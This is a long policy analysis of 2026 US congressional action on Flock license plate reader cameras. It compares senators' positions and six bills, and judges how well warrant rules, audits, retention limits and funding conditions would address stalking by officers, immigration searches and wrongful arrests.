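Whitney suggested that the federal government could withhold law enforcement money from states and localities that did not adopt similar rules. "We're not asking for you to turn the cameras off," he said. He called the warrant requirement "the bare minimum".

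Because he distinguished between old and current records, he could say that none of this would stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car. A hotlist alert for a stolen car does not involve searching its past movements, but an officer who wants to know where someone drove last month would have to persuade a judge.

A warrant requirement would have stopped the Milwaukee officer who tracked his girlfriend, because he had no legitimate investigation to describe to a judge. In *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), the Institute for Justice announced a list of more than 140 cases of misuse, including stalking and wrongful detentions. Its lawyer Robert Frommer said that without a warrant requirement "these types of outrageous abuses are going to continue". He is probably right about stalking, but the Isaacs case shows that a warrant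 requirement would do less to prevent wrongful detentions, which often begin with a search that a judge would have allowed.

Whitney's assurance about missing children also needs a qualification. Police looking for a child often need to know where a car was an hour ago, which is already a historical record. An emergency exception would solve this, and the words "in most cases" leave room for one. Hit-and-run investigations are harder to accommodate because, in cases like the one in Pinal County, police start after the driver has gone, sometimes with only a description. They could apply for a warrant, but that takes time, and a judge may hesitate to approve a search for every dark SUV in an area.

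The firm had already tried to turn its ideas into law in Colorado. In February, Whitney's (2026) *Letter in Support of Senate Bill 26-070* urged a state senate committee to back a bill that required a warrant for historical plate data and restricted sharing. In April the bill's two sponsors announced that it would not go forward that year, as Suderman (2026) wrote on the firm's website. Whitney called the news disappointing. By the time he brought the proposal to Washington, the backlash had grown a great deal.

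### Security tests by outsiders

Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer who criticises surveillance cameras on YouTube, spoke about unauthorised access to the system. He said that Flock did not store its data securely enough, though it seemed to have taken the problem more seriously recently. He wanted Congress to require independent security tests and inspections of private companies that supply surveillance to governments.

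His proposal would help to settle the dispute over stolen passwords between Flock and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Raja Krishnamoorthi. In his written statement, Marlow cited a Wired article, published a week before the hearing, about hackers who had got inside a Flock camera. Such a break-in is consistent with Flock's claim that nobody had hacked its cloud platform, because a camera on a pole, a police officer's password and a company's servers are separate targets. An outside inspector could test each of them and publish the results, so that cities would not have to rely on claims by Flock or its critics.

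Security tests do not stop an officer with a valid login from searching for an ex-wife. Jordan also asked for a federal privacy law comparable to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Such a law could restrict Flock's business, but the European regulation does not cover police work against crime, which has separate EU rules. An American version could leave most Flock searches unaffected unless Congress extended it to the police.

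### Clinics and gun shows

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether Flock's cameras could track women in states with strict abortion laws. Marlow said it would be easy. Hawley, who opposes abortion, agreed with Booker and then asked how hard it would be to build a database of other groups, such as people who attend gun shows. With so much data available, he said, the temptation to use it would be "absolutely incredible, if not irresistible".

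Marlow thanked them for raising both groups. He said abortion patients and gun owners were "part of the same community" when it came to mass surveillance, because once it is possible to control a population, someone will eventually do so. Figueroa reported the whole exchange, which extended the argument about Flock beyond the examples that had divided the parties in 2025.

The comparison is technically sound because an officer can retrieve everything a camera photographed on one day without starting from a name or plate number. If the camera is near a clinic, the result is a list of cars whose drivers may have gone there, and if it is outside a gun show, the result is a list of possible gun owners.

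The Texas search and the earlier report of police scanning plates at gun shows gave the fears some basis. In both cases the drivers had little say over what a future official might look for. Conservatives who trust the present government with the data and liberals in states that protect abortion both have to consider the next government.

Adding gun shows to the filters of 2025 would still leave churchgoers and protesters unprotected. A rule that covers every search would protect all of them without requiring legislators to agree on which groups deserve protection. That made it much easier for Hawley and Booker to be on the same side.

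Marlow paired immigrants with gun owners deliberately, having already put them in the same sentence in his written statement. But Hawley brought up gun shows himself. In Figueroa's account of the exchange, neither senator mentioned immigration, a harder subject for a Republican.

Hawley and Booker share a fear, but a warrant requirement would protect people at a gun show, Hawley's example, better than people at an abortion clinic, Booker's. Going to a gun show is legal, so police would struggle to show a judge probable cause for a list of everyone who went. Where a state has made it a crime to provide an abortion, however, police investigating a provider might well get a warrant for records of the cars outside a clinic. Booker's concern may call for stricter limits on sharing data across state lines, or for not keeping the records at all.

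### Nobody spoke for the cameras

Dragu (2026) noted in *Surveillance CEOs Skip Flock Hearing As Opponents Push for Restrictions* that no advocate of Flock attended. The companies were largely responsible, since they had declined to testify, but the witness list also included none of the many police chiefs who value the cameras.

Kentucky legislators had heard a fuller debate two weeks earlier, when police and a Flock executive defended the system, according to WVXU's *Amid backlash, Kentucky lawmakers signal support for more Flock camera regulations* (2026). Jason Nemes, a Republican leader in the state's House, credited a Flock camera with detecting the teenagers accused of murdering Dannady Greene. He still thought police should need a warrant except in urgent cases, and the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee agreed. Another speaker said no warrant was needed when cameras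 follow a car in real time, because an officer could legally follow the same car. That objection does not affect most of Whitney's proposal, because his warrant requirement concerns past movements.

The Kentucky debate suggests that hearing the best case for the cameras need not weaken support for requiring a warrant, and can make that support more credible because legislators know what they may be giving up. The senators had less evidence to consider. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, mentioned that cameras had saved people in her state, but no witness could tell the panel how many investigations begin with a search of old records, or how long police would wait for a judge. Whitney's claim that his bill would not stop police from finding missing children or stolen cars therefore went largely untested.

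Flock had been willing to make its case elsewhere. In March, Kane (2026), in *H8077*, told a Rhode Island House committee that the cameras helped to recover stolen cars, bring missing children home and close cases that would "otherwise stay cold". Senators could have asked Flock for the evidence behind that last claim, and asked which restrictions it would accept. According to Chenoweth (2026), in *Facing backlash, Flock calls for state rules on its cameras*, the company agreed in November that the cameras needed further guardrails, but "guardrails" can mean anything from a better audit to a judge's approval.

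Robles (2026) reported in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* that Hawley used the hearing to criticise the manufacturers for relying on police agencies to police themselves. In the case of his most sympathetic witness, an agency had misinterpreted an accurate photograph. Nobody from the Florida Highway Patrol was on the panel to explain why investigators had arrested the owner of a black car when the paint was maroon.

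## Which senators joined, and what each asked for

By early December 2026, at least nine senators had acted or spoken publicly on plate readers: six Democrats, two Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders.

| Senator | Party and state | Date | Action | Main concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Wyden | Democrat, Oregon | 16 October 2025 | Wrote to Flock | Misuse that Flock did not try to detect | Communities should reconsider the cameras |
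| Ed Markey | Democrat, Massachusetts | November 2025 | Wrote to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Software that decides which drivers look suspicious | The agency should stop using the system |
| Josh Hawley | Republican, Missouri | 26 August 2026 | Opened an inquiry, then held a hearing and introduced a bill | A private national database without rules from Congress | Federal limits on the companies and on police searches |
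| Bernie Sanders | Independent, Vermont | 27 August 2026 | Promised a bill, which he introduced on 2 October | Companies profiting from government tracking | End federal use and funding |
| Katie Britt | Republican, Alabama | 22 September 2026 | Wrote to the Justice Department with Warnock | Misuse by a few officers | National guidance, audits and discipline |
| Raphael Warnock | Democrat, Georgia | 22 September 2026 | Wrote to the Justice Department with Britt | Misuse that nobody has found yet | National standards and oversight of federal money |
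| Richard Durbin | Democrat, Illinois | 23 September 2026 | Spoke at the hearing | The number of cameras and how much they record | A balance of privacy and security, led by Congress |
| Cory Booker | Democrat, New Jersey | 23 September 2026 | Questioned a witness at the hearing | Tracking of women who seek abortions | None reported |
| Jeff Merkley | Democrat, Oregon | 2 October 2026 | Introduced the bill with Sanders | Federal support for mass surveillance | End federal use and funding |

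### Seven old allies and two Republicans

Seven of the nine had worked together on police technology before. In January 2024 Warnock and colleagues asked the Justice Department how it funded and supervised facial recognition, citing the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They complained that the tools could be inaccurate, "especially with respect to race and ethnicity", according to the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to DOJ re Facial Recognition and Title VI* (2024). The 18 signatories named in Truthout's *Democratic Senators Ask DOJ if Facial Recognition Tech Violates Civil Rights Act* include Sanders and all six Democrats in the table, but no Republican.

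On the Democratic side, then, an existing group of critics had turned to another technology. Hawley and Britt were the new arrivals.

Markey's letter, which has had less attention than Wyden's, urged CBP to "immediately cease using" a system that combined plate readers with predictive algorithms. The Associated Press had found that the agency was watching millions of drivers and detaining people whose travel patterns it considered suspicious. Markey called it "deeply chilling" that officers could detain an American solely because an algorithm flagged their driving. The Institute for Justice (2025), which represented a driver stopped under the programme, applauded him. A liberal Democrat and a libertarian law firm therefore agreed about plate readers ten months before Hawley's hearing.

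The ACLU also fears that police could ask AI software to pick out suspicious cars. Chad Marlow's example of this was hypothetical for Flock, but a federal agency was already doing something similar in the border programme.

Mike Lee and Rand Paul, the two Republicans who had done most to promote warrant rules in the Senate, have made no known public statement on plate readers and taken no known public action on them. This is surprising, given Paul's 2024 amendment on purchased data. One possible reason is that Flock is mainly a tool of local police, whom Paul had praised in the debate on that amendment. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Thomas Massie has similar views and introduced two bills in the House.

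Richard Blumenthal, Hawley's most frequent partner on AI, did not join. His absence is easier to understand because he voted against every proposed limit on Section 702 in 2024.

Of the two Republican senators who acted, Hawley had spent years fighting technology companies, and Britt presented herself as a supporter of the police who wanted to stop a few officers from abusing a useful tool. Neither relied mainly on the libertarian arguments that most of the House Republicans had made.

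### Durbin's balance

Durbin told the hearing that police and other agencies had gone far beyond using plate readers to enforce tolls. He was concerned about the number of cameras and the amount of information they gather. He said the Constitution does not mention privacy but courts have inferred a protection for it. Roll Call reported that he said of privacy and security, "I think there is a balance," and that "Congress needs to lead the way."

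Hawley instead said Congress had to find a way to "protect and enforce the Bill of Rights" whatever the technology. If privacy is a right to enforce rather than something to balance against security, the number of crimes the cameras solve matters less, because even a very useful search may need a judge's approval. The practical difference may be small, however, because Hawley also wants police to keep using the cameras.

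Roll Call did not report Durbin proposing any particular rule. His 2024 amendment on Section 702, which required a court order to read an American's messages but not to search for them, gives some idea of what he considers a fair balance. A similar rule for plate readers, which Durbin hasn't proposed, might let an officer check whether the system held records of a car but require a judge's approval to see where the car had been. Investigators would get a quick first answer, and the detailed history that worries critics most would be protected.

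### What Britt and Warnock asked the Justice Department

Britt and Warnock sent their letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche on 22 September, the day before the hearing. *Senator Britt pushes for DOJ oversight of Flock cameras* (Knowles, 2026) reports that they asked the Justice Department to advise state and local police on preventing misuse. They suggested audits, reviews by supervisors, and tighter control over who can log in. They also said officers who deliberately abused the system should face discipline, including dismissal or prosecution where justified.

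They also wanted answers to several questions by 21 October:

- How much federal money had gone towards plate readers, and what oversight came with it?
- Did agencies that received grants get training on who may see the data and how long to keep it?
- Did the department know of misconduct involving systems it had helped to fund?
- Could it impose financial penalties or require an agency to correct its practices after abuse?
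- Had federal agencies audited their own systems for unauthorised searches?

The last question may be the most awkward for the department, because it asks about the federal government's own searches.

As evidence, the senators counted at least 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In at least 30 cases, the officer had allegedly stalked a current or former partner or a romantic interest. One police chief had allegedly searched for the cars of a former partner and her daughter about 600 times in 13 months.

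Britt spoke of "a small number of bad actors". *Congress is playing catch-up with Flock cameras* (Jones, 2026) reports that the senators put Flock's monthly active users at 140,000, so 50 officers would be about one user in 2,800. But Warnock thought the known cases might be "just the tip of the iceberg", because no robust system existed for finding the others.

Cases in Georgia, Warnock's home state, offer some support for his view. 95.5 WSB's *Sen. Warnock asks Justice Department to set up national standards* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Georgia officers had faced charges. If the senators' total includes them, Georgia accounts for about a quarter of it but only around 3 per cent of the American population. Georgia officers may have more cameras to misuse, or may behave worse than officers elsewhere. But it seems at least as likely that Georgia agencies have looked harder for misuse,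 in which case similar audits in other states would find many more cases.

Britt supported the cameras despite her criticism. She told Jones that they had helped Alabama police investigate murders and burglaries and, recently, find a person with dementia. She wanted officers to have "every tool in their toolbox", but said that "rogue" officers had used the cameras in ways nobody intended. At the hearing, she again mentioned both rescues and abuses in her state.

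As Knowles and Jones describe it, the letter does not call for a warrant requirement or a ban, and it makes no demands of Flock. Several of its suggestions resemble the changes Flock had announced in August. Those changes also included locking out users whose activity looked abnormal until an administrator had reviewed it. National guidance could still reach further than Flock's changes, because it would also apply to Axon's and Motorola's customers. But police departments can ignore guidance, which is why the questions about money matter.

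### Federal money as leverage

The Justice Department helps local police buy technology. Jones cites its Byrne grants as an example, which provide hundreds of millions of dollars for criminal justice, including equipment and information systems. In the summer of 2026 the department announced a separate $300 million programme that listed plate readers and AI systems among the things cities could buy.

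The department was offering to pay for more cameras when Britt and Warnock asked how it supervised the existing ones. It was unclear how much the department had already spent on plate readers, so the senators could not tell how much influence it had over the police who use them.

If the department made regular audits a condition of its grants, police forces would have to carry them out to get the money. This would be milder than Massie's proposal to cut off most federal money, but it would not cover many cameras, such as those Texas paid for with its insurance charge.

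Warnock had also asked the department about funding and oversight in 2024, in a letter about racial bias in facial recognition that no Republican signed. Britt did sign the plate-reader letter, which concerned officers who stalk women. This fits the pattern among House Republicans, who found it easier to object to police misconduct than to immigration searches. But two letters are slim evidence, and the public had also become much more hostile to the cameras by September 2026.

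### The attorney general's reply

No published answer to the letter had appeared by early December, but Blanche gave his general view on 6 November, 16 days after the deadline. *AG Blanche Says License Plate Readers Don't Affect Privacy* (lamplighter, 2026), a Drudge Retort user's repost of a Politico story, reports that he called fears about the cameras "misinformation" and said that existing plate-reader networks raised no privacy concerns. Wyden called Blanche's comments "out of touch".

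Some conservatives disliked the remarks too. Kyrylenko (2026) pointed out in *Attorney General Blanche Dismisses Privacy Fears Over Flock Surveillance Cameras*, published in the right-wing magazine The New American, that Blanche was defending plate readers while bipartisan opposition and reports of police abuse were growing.

Blanche's remarks did not address the letter's main subject. An attorney general who believes that photographing cars on a public road invades nobody's privacy can still say how many federally funded systems police have misused. Britt herself supports the technology, so she could agree with Blanche about its value while continuing to press for the figures.

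### Flock's home state and its neighbour

Warnock, one of the two senators who wrote the letter, represents Georgia, where Flock is based. The other represents neighboring Alabama. The charges against Georgia officers were reason enough for Warnock to act. He put the burden on police and the Justice Department, but there is no evidence that he did so to spare a local employer, and he also told reporters that the technology "can't be trusted to manage itself".

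On the day of the letter, Atlanta's city council released details of a proposal to let residents comment before the city introduced or expanded surveillance technology, and to give them a way to report misuse. Warnock argued that local rules could not solve the problem (Dukes, 2026, *Warnock demands DOJ action on police license plate reader abuse*). His argument follows from the network search, which lets police in other states look up Atlanta drivers. Atlanta can discipline its own officers but has no authority over those in other states.

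Alabama's state rules require agencies to log access and restrict commercial use, but they are looser on retention, letting police keep the data for up to five years. Arthur Orr, a Republican state senator from Decatur, said possible changes included warrants for some searches, shorter retention and tougher penalties. Britt's requests to Blanche were milder, though Orr's comments suggest that Alabama politics did not prevent a Republican from asking for more.

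### One joint act and seven parallel ones

By early October 2026, the Senate had produced one letter or bill on the issue signed by members of both parties, the Britt–Warnock letter. That count excludes any separate criticism of the same company by senators of different parties. Jones called the letter the Senate's first bipartisan action specifically on plate readers.

At least seven other letters and bills came from one side alone, treating Hawley's letters to the three competitors as a single act:

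- Wyden's letter to Flock and his request to the Federal Trade Commission, which a House Democrat also signed.
- Markey's letter to CBP.
- Hawley's letter to Flock, his letters to its competitors, and his bill.
- The bill from Sanders and Merkley.

The hearing falls somewhere between the two groups. Hawley called it as chairman, but the Democrats Durbin and Booker took part and raised similar concerns. Taking part did not commit any of the senators to a common remedy.

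News coverage sometimes made separate actions sound like cooperation. KTNV's *Bipartisan push for investigation into Flock Safety cameras grows amid misuse allegations* described Hawley's inquiry and Sanders's promise the next day to introduce his own bill, but it did not say that Sanders had joined Hawley's investigation. Five weeks later, the two senators introduced separate bills two days apart. Smalley named no Democrat alongside Hawley and no Republican alongside Sanders and Merkley.

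Hawley had no Democratic partner, although he had usually found one for his AI bills and one of those partners, Durbin, served on the subcommittee with him. Britt, a Republican, and Warnock, a Democrat, did act together on plate readers, but their request was modest. They asked an executive department for advice and information, which committed neither of them to a vote on what police may do.

### Defenders and absentees

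No senator is known to have argued publicly that the cameras should continue without new safeguards. Britt came closest to defending them, calling them "a valuable tool for law enforcement", but in the same statement asked for measures to prevent misuse. Warnock also accepted that the technology has legitimate uses. The strongest defences in Washington came from the Trump administration, where the president, Blanche and FBI Director Kash Patel all supported plate readers.

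Of the 53 Republican senators in September 2026, 51 had taken no known public step on the issue. The number who stayed silent may be lower, because a senator may have answered a question from a local newspaper or spoken at a town meeting. The count is also weak evidence of their views, since some may have agreed with the president and others may have considered the cameras a matter for the states.

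Only a small minority of senators in either party actively opposed Flock, though opposition was more common on the Democratic side. Seven of the 47 Democrats and independents took part, or about 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of the Republicans.

Republicans had reasons to keep quiet, since only a minority of their voters opposed the cameras and the president had endorsed them. Britt wrote her letter after that endorsement, but she praised the technology and so did not contradict him. Hawley took a greater political risk by introducing a bill to restrict it.

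## The bills in Congress and where the allies disagree

Between April and early October 2026, members of Congress proposed at least six bills to restrict plate readers. Their sponsors had similar complaints but chose different remedies. Some bills would set rules for police searches or require a warrant, while others would cut off federal money or stop federal agencies from using the cameras. None would directly order every town to remove its cameras.

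| Bill | Sponsors at launch | Method | Whom it would mainly restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Accountability Act (April) | Massie, Boebert | Warrant | Federal and local agencies |
| PRIVACY Act (July) | Self, Crane, Clyde | Warrant | Federal agents |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act, H.R. 9800 (July) | Burchett | Federal ban, funding cut | Federal agencies, and local agencies that spend federal money on cameras |
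| Flock-Off Act, H.R. 10221 (September) | Massie, Burlison and five others | Funding cut | Agencies that spend federal money on cameras |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (announced 30 September) | Hawley | Rules for use | Companies and police |
| Ban Flock Act (announced 2 October) | Sanders, Merkley, Ocasio-Cortez | Federal ban, funding cut, lawsuits | Federal agencies, and state and local governments that want federal aid |

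### Hawley's rules for searches

Hawley called Flock's system "a nightmare for individual liberties", according to Zeff (2026), in *Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold*. His bill would nevertheless let the system continue, under conditions that Smalley and Hardin (2026), in *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act*, described:

- Companies and local governments could not sell or share drivers' location data with anyone outside government, and outside vendors could not see it.
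- Officers would need written approval before a search. Every search would leave an audit log, and supervisors would regularly check for warning signs.
- Agencies would delete records after ten days.
- Companies would have to encrypt the data, store it in the United States and avoid hardware and software from foreign adversaries.
- The networks could not include facial recognition.
- The public could not obtain driver data through records requests.

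The ten-day rule exempts active investigations, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage* (Cox, 2026).

No published account of the bill mentions a warrant. This is surprising, because Hawley voted for warrant requirements in the Section 702 debates and had heard a witness call a warrant "the bare minimum" one week earlier. The approval would apparently come from within the police. A supervisor can catch a careless or dishonest search, but works for the same agency as the officer and may not have to ask for probable cause.

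Supervisors would also have many searches to approve. The nationwide searches in EFF's data averaged about 63,000 a day, or roughly a dozen for each of Flock's 5,000 police customers and far more for a big-city department. A supervisor could review a dozen a day, but might soon stop reading them closely, especially if "investigation" still counts as a reason.

Unless the approval rule also covers hotlists, an officer who wants to follow someone could get around it by adding the person's plate to a hotlist instead of searching for it.

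Hawley's best-known complaint was that Congress "never authorized" a national network, but his bill would come close to authorising one because it restricts sharing only when the recipient is outside government. The Texas sheriff's office that searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion could do so again with a signature from its own side, without agreement from anyone in Illinois or Washington State. The bill also doesn't appear to cover searches for people by their clothing, which Flock acknowledged in its letter to Hawley and which a ban on facial recognition would not stop.

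The effect of the ten-day limit would depend on how long each customer keeps its records now. Flock's default for new customers is already seven days, so the limit would not affect a town that accepts the default. Existing customers that keep records for 30 days would have to delete them 20 days sooner, and Alabama's police, whose state rules allow five years, would lose nearly all their old records. If every Flock customer kept its records for 30 days, the network would hold about 20 billion of them at any time. A ten-day limit would reduce that to under 7 billion.

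Hawley has also not explained publicly how the government would enforce these rules. The published descriptions include no fine, criminal penalty or right for drivers to sue, although several of his AI bills relied on lawsuits. Without a penalty, the approval rule would depend on departments to discipline their own officers, and Hawley had criticised the manufacturers at the hearing for relying on the same thing.

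It is also unclear whether the bill would override stricter state laws, such as those in Illinois and Virginia. If it left those laws in place, it would set a national minimum. If it replaced them, drivers in both states could have less protection than they do now, and Flock would get the single set of federal rules it has said it wants.

### What the Ban Flock Act would ban

The Ban Flock Act would stop federal agencies from using plate readers made by any company, but it would not ban Flock itself. The agencies also could not use data from anyone else's cameras, according to Rowe (2026), in *AOC, Sanders, Merkley roll out bill to ban Flock cameras*. This second rule matters more because federal agents have mostly relied on local police for access.

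The rule would also end the FBI's plan to buy access to plate readers across the country. Cox reported that House Democrats Greg Casar and Shontel Brown had recently asked the bureau's director how he intended to get that access. The published descriptions of Hawley's bill include no provision that would stop the plan.

The act would restrict local police through conditions on federal aid. To keep getting aid from several federal departments, a state or local government would need a law or policy prohibiting plate readers, according to *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026). The departments include Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Health and Human Services. Cameras that only collect tolls would be exempt.

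This would put great pressure on a city. It might accept losing a police grant, but few mayors would give up housing and transport money to keep some cameras. The pressure could also be the act's main legal weakness. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal money, and in 1987 it upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But in 2012 it held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, because that left them no real choice. If the act covers Medicaid, which the Department of Health and Human Services runs, a state would have a strong case against it. A version limited to police grants would be much safer legally.

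The act would also let people sue the federal government if plate readers violated their rights, so the federal ban could be enforced without relying on the agencies themselves. But it would not help someone stalked by a local police officer, since that lawsuit would be against a city.

Ludwig also described a clause that would let Congress later allow police to use plate readers for a specific purpose, with privacy restrictions that include deleting the data after 48 hours. The clause adds little legally, since Congress can always change its own laws, but it shows that the sponsors of the most restrictive Senate bill can imagine police using the cameras. With a 48-hour limit, the network would hold around 1.3 billion records at a time, about a fifth as many as under Hawley's limit.

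Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez talk about the companies much as Hawley does. In Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026), Sanders warned of "a handful of AI oligarchs", and Ocasio-Cortez said she wanted to protect people from "both corporate and government surveillance". But their examples differ from his. The announcement cited Flock's sharing of data with immigration officials, and police searches connected with protests against immigration raids and with the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. A Republican could agree with them about oligarchs and still not want to sponsor a bill presented that way.

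### The Republican bills in the House

The Flock-Off Act would also use federal funding as leverage, but its terms are much milder. According to the office of Rep. Eric Burlison, it would ban the use of federal funds to buy, run or upgrade plate readers or biometric cameras, which identify people by features such as their face or the way they walk. The ban would also cover subscriptions, databases and data-sharing deals. Federal agencies would have 180 days to remove systems they had bought with federal money. State and local agencies would have the same time to stop using theirs or lose further money from the programme that paid for them.

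If a town spent $100,000 of a federal grant on cameras, the agency that awarded it would give the town no more money from that programme until the town had repaid the Treasury.

Massie said his act would withhold money from places that "deploy Flock cameras", as the Ban Flock Act would, but Police1 pointed out that his would leave locally funded systems alone. A town that bought 20 cameras with its own taxes could keep both the cameras and its federal grants under Massie's act, but would have to choose between them under the Ban Flock Act. Massie's approach suits a libertarian who objects to spending federal taxpayers' money on surveillance but doesn't want Washington to tell towns how to spend their own money.

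The Flock-Off Act makes exceptions for toll cameras and for cameras within a mile of the northern or southern border that help to detect illegal entry and smuggling. The one-mile limit is tight enough that Customs and Border Protection would have to remove any readers it had bought for use further inland, which would give Ed Markey much of what he demanded from the agency in 2025. The act is the only one of the six bills to launch with sponsors from both parties, though Ro Khanna was the only Democrat. In *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026), *Reason* treated the act as a sign of how far opposition had spread.

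Burchett's bill is closer to the Ban Flock Act than to anything Hawley has proposed. It would bar federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing plate readers, and would stop states and towns from spending federal money on them. A federal agency that obtained plate-reader data would have to delete it within 30 days, and nobody could use it in court, according to the Washington Examiner. Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, and Sanders, a Vermont socialist, therefore want almost the same rules for federal agencies. They differ on local police, who could still use cameras paid for without federal money under Burchett's bill. They also differ on enforcement, because Burchett would exclude the data as evidence while Sanders would allow lawsuits.

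Massie and Boebert's warrant bill is the broadest in the agencies it covers. Both local and federal agencies would need probable cause, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Self's warrant rule would apply only to federal agents.

Some conservatives prefer funding cuts because they think Congress has no power to do more. Kirkwood (2026), in *Resistance to Flock's Eye of Sauron Grows in Congress*, called a federal ban on the cameras unconstitutional. That claim is too broad. Congress can't order state officers to carry out federal policy (*Printz v. United States*, 1997), but it can regulate businesses that operate across state lines, as Flock plainly does. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that limits how states may disclose the personal details in their driver records, and Hawley's ban on selling plate data is similar. Congress has also required local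 police to get court orders for wiretaps since 1968. A law ordering every sheriff to take down his own cameras would be harder to defend, but none of the six bills does that.

### Three searches under the bills

Three kinds of case have come up repeatedly in the dispute over Flock: officers tracking former partners, local police running searches on behalf of immigration agents, and arrests based on photographs taken some distance from the crime. The bills would handle these cases quite differently.

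| Bill | Tracking a former partner | Searching for immigration agents | Arrest after a distant sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Flock Abuse Act | Would prevent many cases | Would not prevent it | Would not prevent it |
| Ban Flock Act | Only if the place gives up its cameras | Would bar federal agents from using the results | Only if the place gives up its cameras |
| Surveillance Accountability Act | Would forbid it | Would prevent many cases | Probably would not prevent it |
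| Flock-Off Act | Only if federal money supports the cameras | Only if federal money supports the cameras | Only if federal money supports the cameras |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act | Only if federal money supports the cameras | Would bar federal agents from using the results | Only if federal money supports the cameras |

**The officer and his former partner.** Apart from a warrant requirement, Hawley's bill offers the best protection in this case. The Milwaukee officer who always typed "investigation" would have needed a colleague's approval for each search, and the colleague would probably have asked which investigation he meant. But approval within a department is a poor check on the person who runs it. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend 164 times, and his subordinates could hardly have refused him.

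Deleting records after ten days would help less than it seems to. Each search would show only ten days of someone's movements, but an officer who searched every ten days could piece together a whole year with 37 searches. Many of the known stalkers searched far more often.

A judge would have no reason to approve such a search, and the officer would know it. But a warrant law alone doesn't stop anyone from logging in. It works best if the software blocks a search until the officer enters a warrant number that somebody can check. The Ban Flock Act would have prevented the Milwaukee searches only if the city had given up its cameras to keep its federal aid.

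Hawley's bill would not have stopped Florida's wildlife police from searching Flock's network on ICE's behalf. The limit on sharing would not have applied because ICE is part of the government, and a supervisor who supported the work could have approved every search. The written approvals would at least have shown who approved the searches.

The Ban Flock Act would make it unlawful for ICE to use what the Florida officers found. But officers often do these favours informally, and a phone call to an agent leaves little record. The right to sue would help only people who discovered how the agents had found them.

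Burchett's bill would have a similar effect. Its rule against using the data in court might matter less in deportation cases, because immigration judges work for the Justice Department, not for the ordinary courts. Whether the rule protects anyone from deportation could therefore depend on how the bill defines a court.

A warrant requirement would block many of these searches for a different reason. Entering the country illegally is a crime, but overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation, and ICE's own officials, not judges, sign its warrants for civil arrests. If Massie and Boebert's bill requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime, police often could not get a warrant for someone who had only overstayed. Self's bill would require federal agents to get a warrant, but it might not cover a local officer who did the search for them as a favour.

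The warrant bill from two Republicans would limit immigration searches more than Hawley's bill would, even though their party supports immigration enforcement. The two may accept that limit in order to get a general rule, but other Republicans could demand an exception because of it.

The bills would have done least to prevent the arrest of Lindsey Isaacs. A supervisor would surely have approved the search after a fatal crash, and a judge probably would have too. Hawley's deletion rule would have let police keep the distant photograph for their investigation. If Florida had banned its plate readers to keep its federal aid, investigators might never have found her car, but they would also have lost a legitimate way to look for the driver who fled.

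No published description of the six bills mentions a requirement that police find independent evidence before arresting someone based on plate reader data. Such a rule would add little work for police in a sound case, because they would normally have that evidence anyway. Hawley centred his hearing on Isaacs, but the bill he then proposed would probably not have kept her out of jail.

### Closing the records

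Hawley's bill would exempt driver data from public records requests, with good reason, because the data is nearly as dangerous in private hands as in a police officer's. If anyone could request a city's license plate photographs, a violent man could find out where his former wife parks, and an employer could look up which workers had been near a union meeting.

But most of what the public knows about misuse of the cameras comes from records, such as the Danville search log and the published logs in which the two Milwaukee victims found their plates. Hawley cited 404 Media's reporting at his hearing, and much of that reporting relied on the same kinds of records.

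The bill's effect on research depends on what "driver data" means. If it covers only the photographs and locations, researchers could still study who searched and why. If it also covers search logs, because they contain plate numbers, researchers could lose the best source of evidence against the practice the bill is meant to stop. Police supervisors would still check the logs, but nobody outside the police would review their work.

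Congress could protect both interests by keeping location records closed and having agencies publish their search logs with the plate numbers removed. Agencies could also tell drivers on request whether anyone had looked up their car. Police could withhold entries from open investigations for a limited time. These disclosures would have been enough for the Milwaukee couple, who only needed to know that somebody was searching for them.

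Even local officials sometimes don't know about all the cameras in their area. Smalley reported that St. Lucie County, Florida, had discovered 14 Flock cameras that it had not issued permits for. A public register of cameras would be easy to add to any of the bills and would also help establish how many there are.

### A ban or better rules

The ACLU welcomed the bills but favored banning the cameras over regulating them. Chad Marlow told Smalley that having sponsors from both parties was "a very good sign" and that Congress should now unite behind one bill to keep people safe from plate readers. "The only way to fully do that is with a ban," he added.

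By that measure, even the Ban Flock Act falls short. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, called it "the gold standard", but was praising what the act does at the federal level. The campaign site DeFlock The USA acknowledged in *Ban Flock Act* (2026) that a federal ban would not automatically stop local police from running their own systems. The act's funding conditions might persuade many of them to stop, but places that could do without the money would carry on.

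The main argument for a ban is that rules can change after the cameras are installed. A later Congress can lengthen the retention period, a company can reinterpret its policy, and neither one binds a hacker. As long as the system records every driver, any failure exposes them all. Hawley (2026), in *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, emphasized that almost every photograph shows a driver who did nothing wrong. His bill would let the cameras keep taking those photographs and would only limit what happens to them afterwards.

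Supporters of regulated use reply that the cameras help, as they did after the hit-and-run in Pinal County. Jim Runestad, a Republican state senator in Michigan, proposed safeguards instead of a ban. He called constant data collection "a drastic overreach" but said the technology could greatly help in some emergencies, according to Michigan Public's *Bipartisan push grows for stricter rules on license plate reader cameras* (2026).

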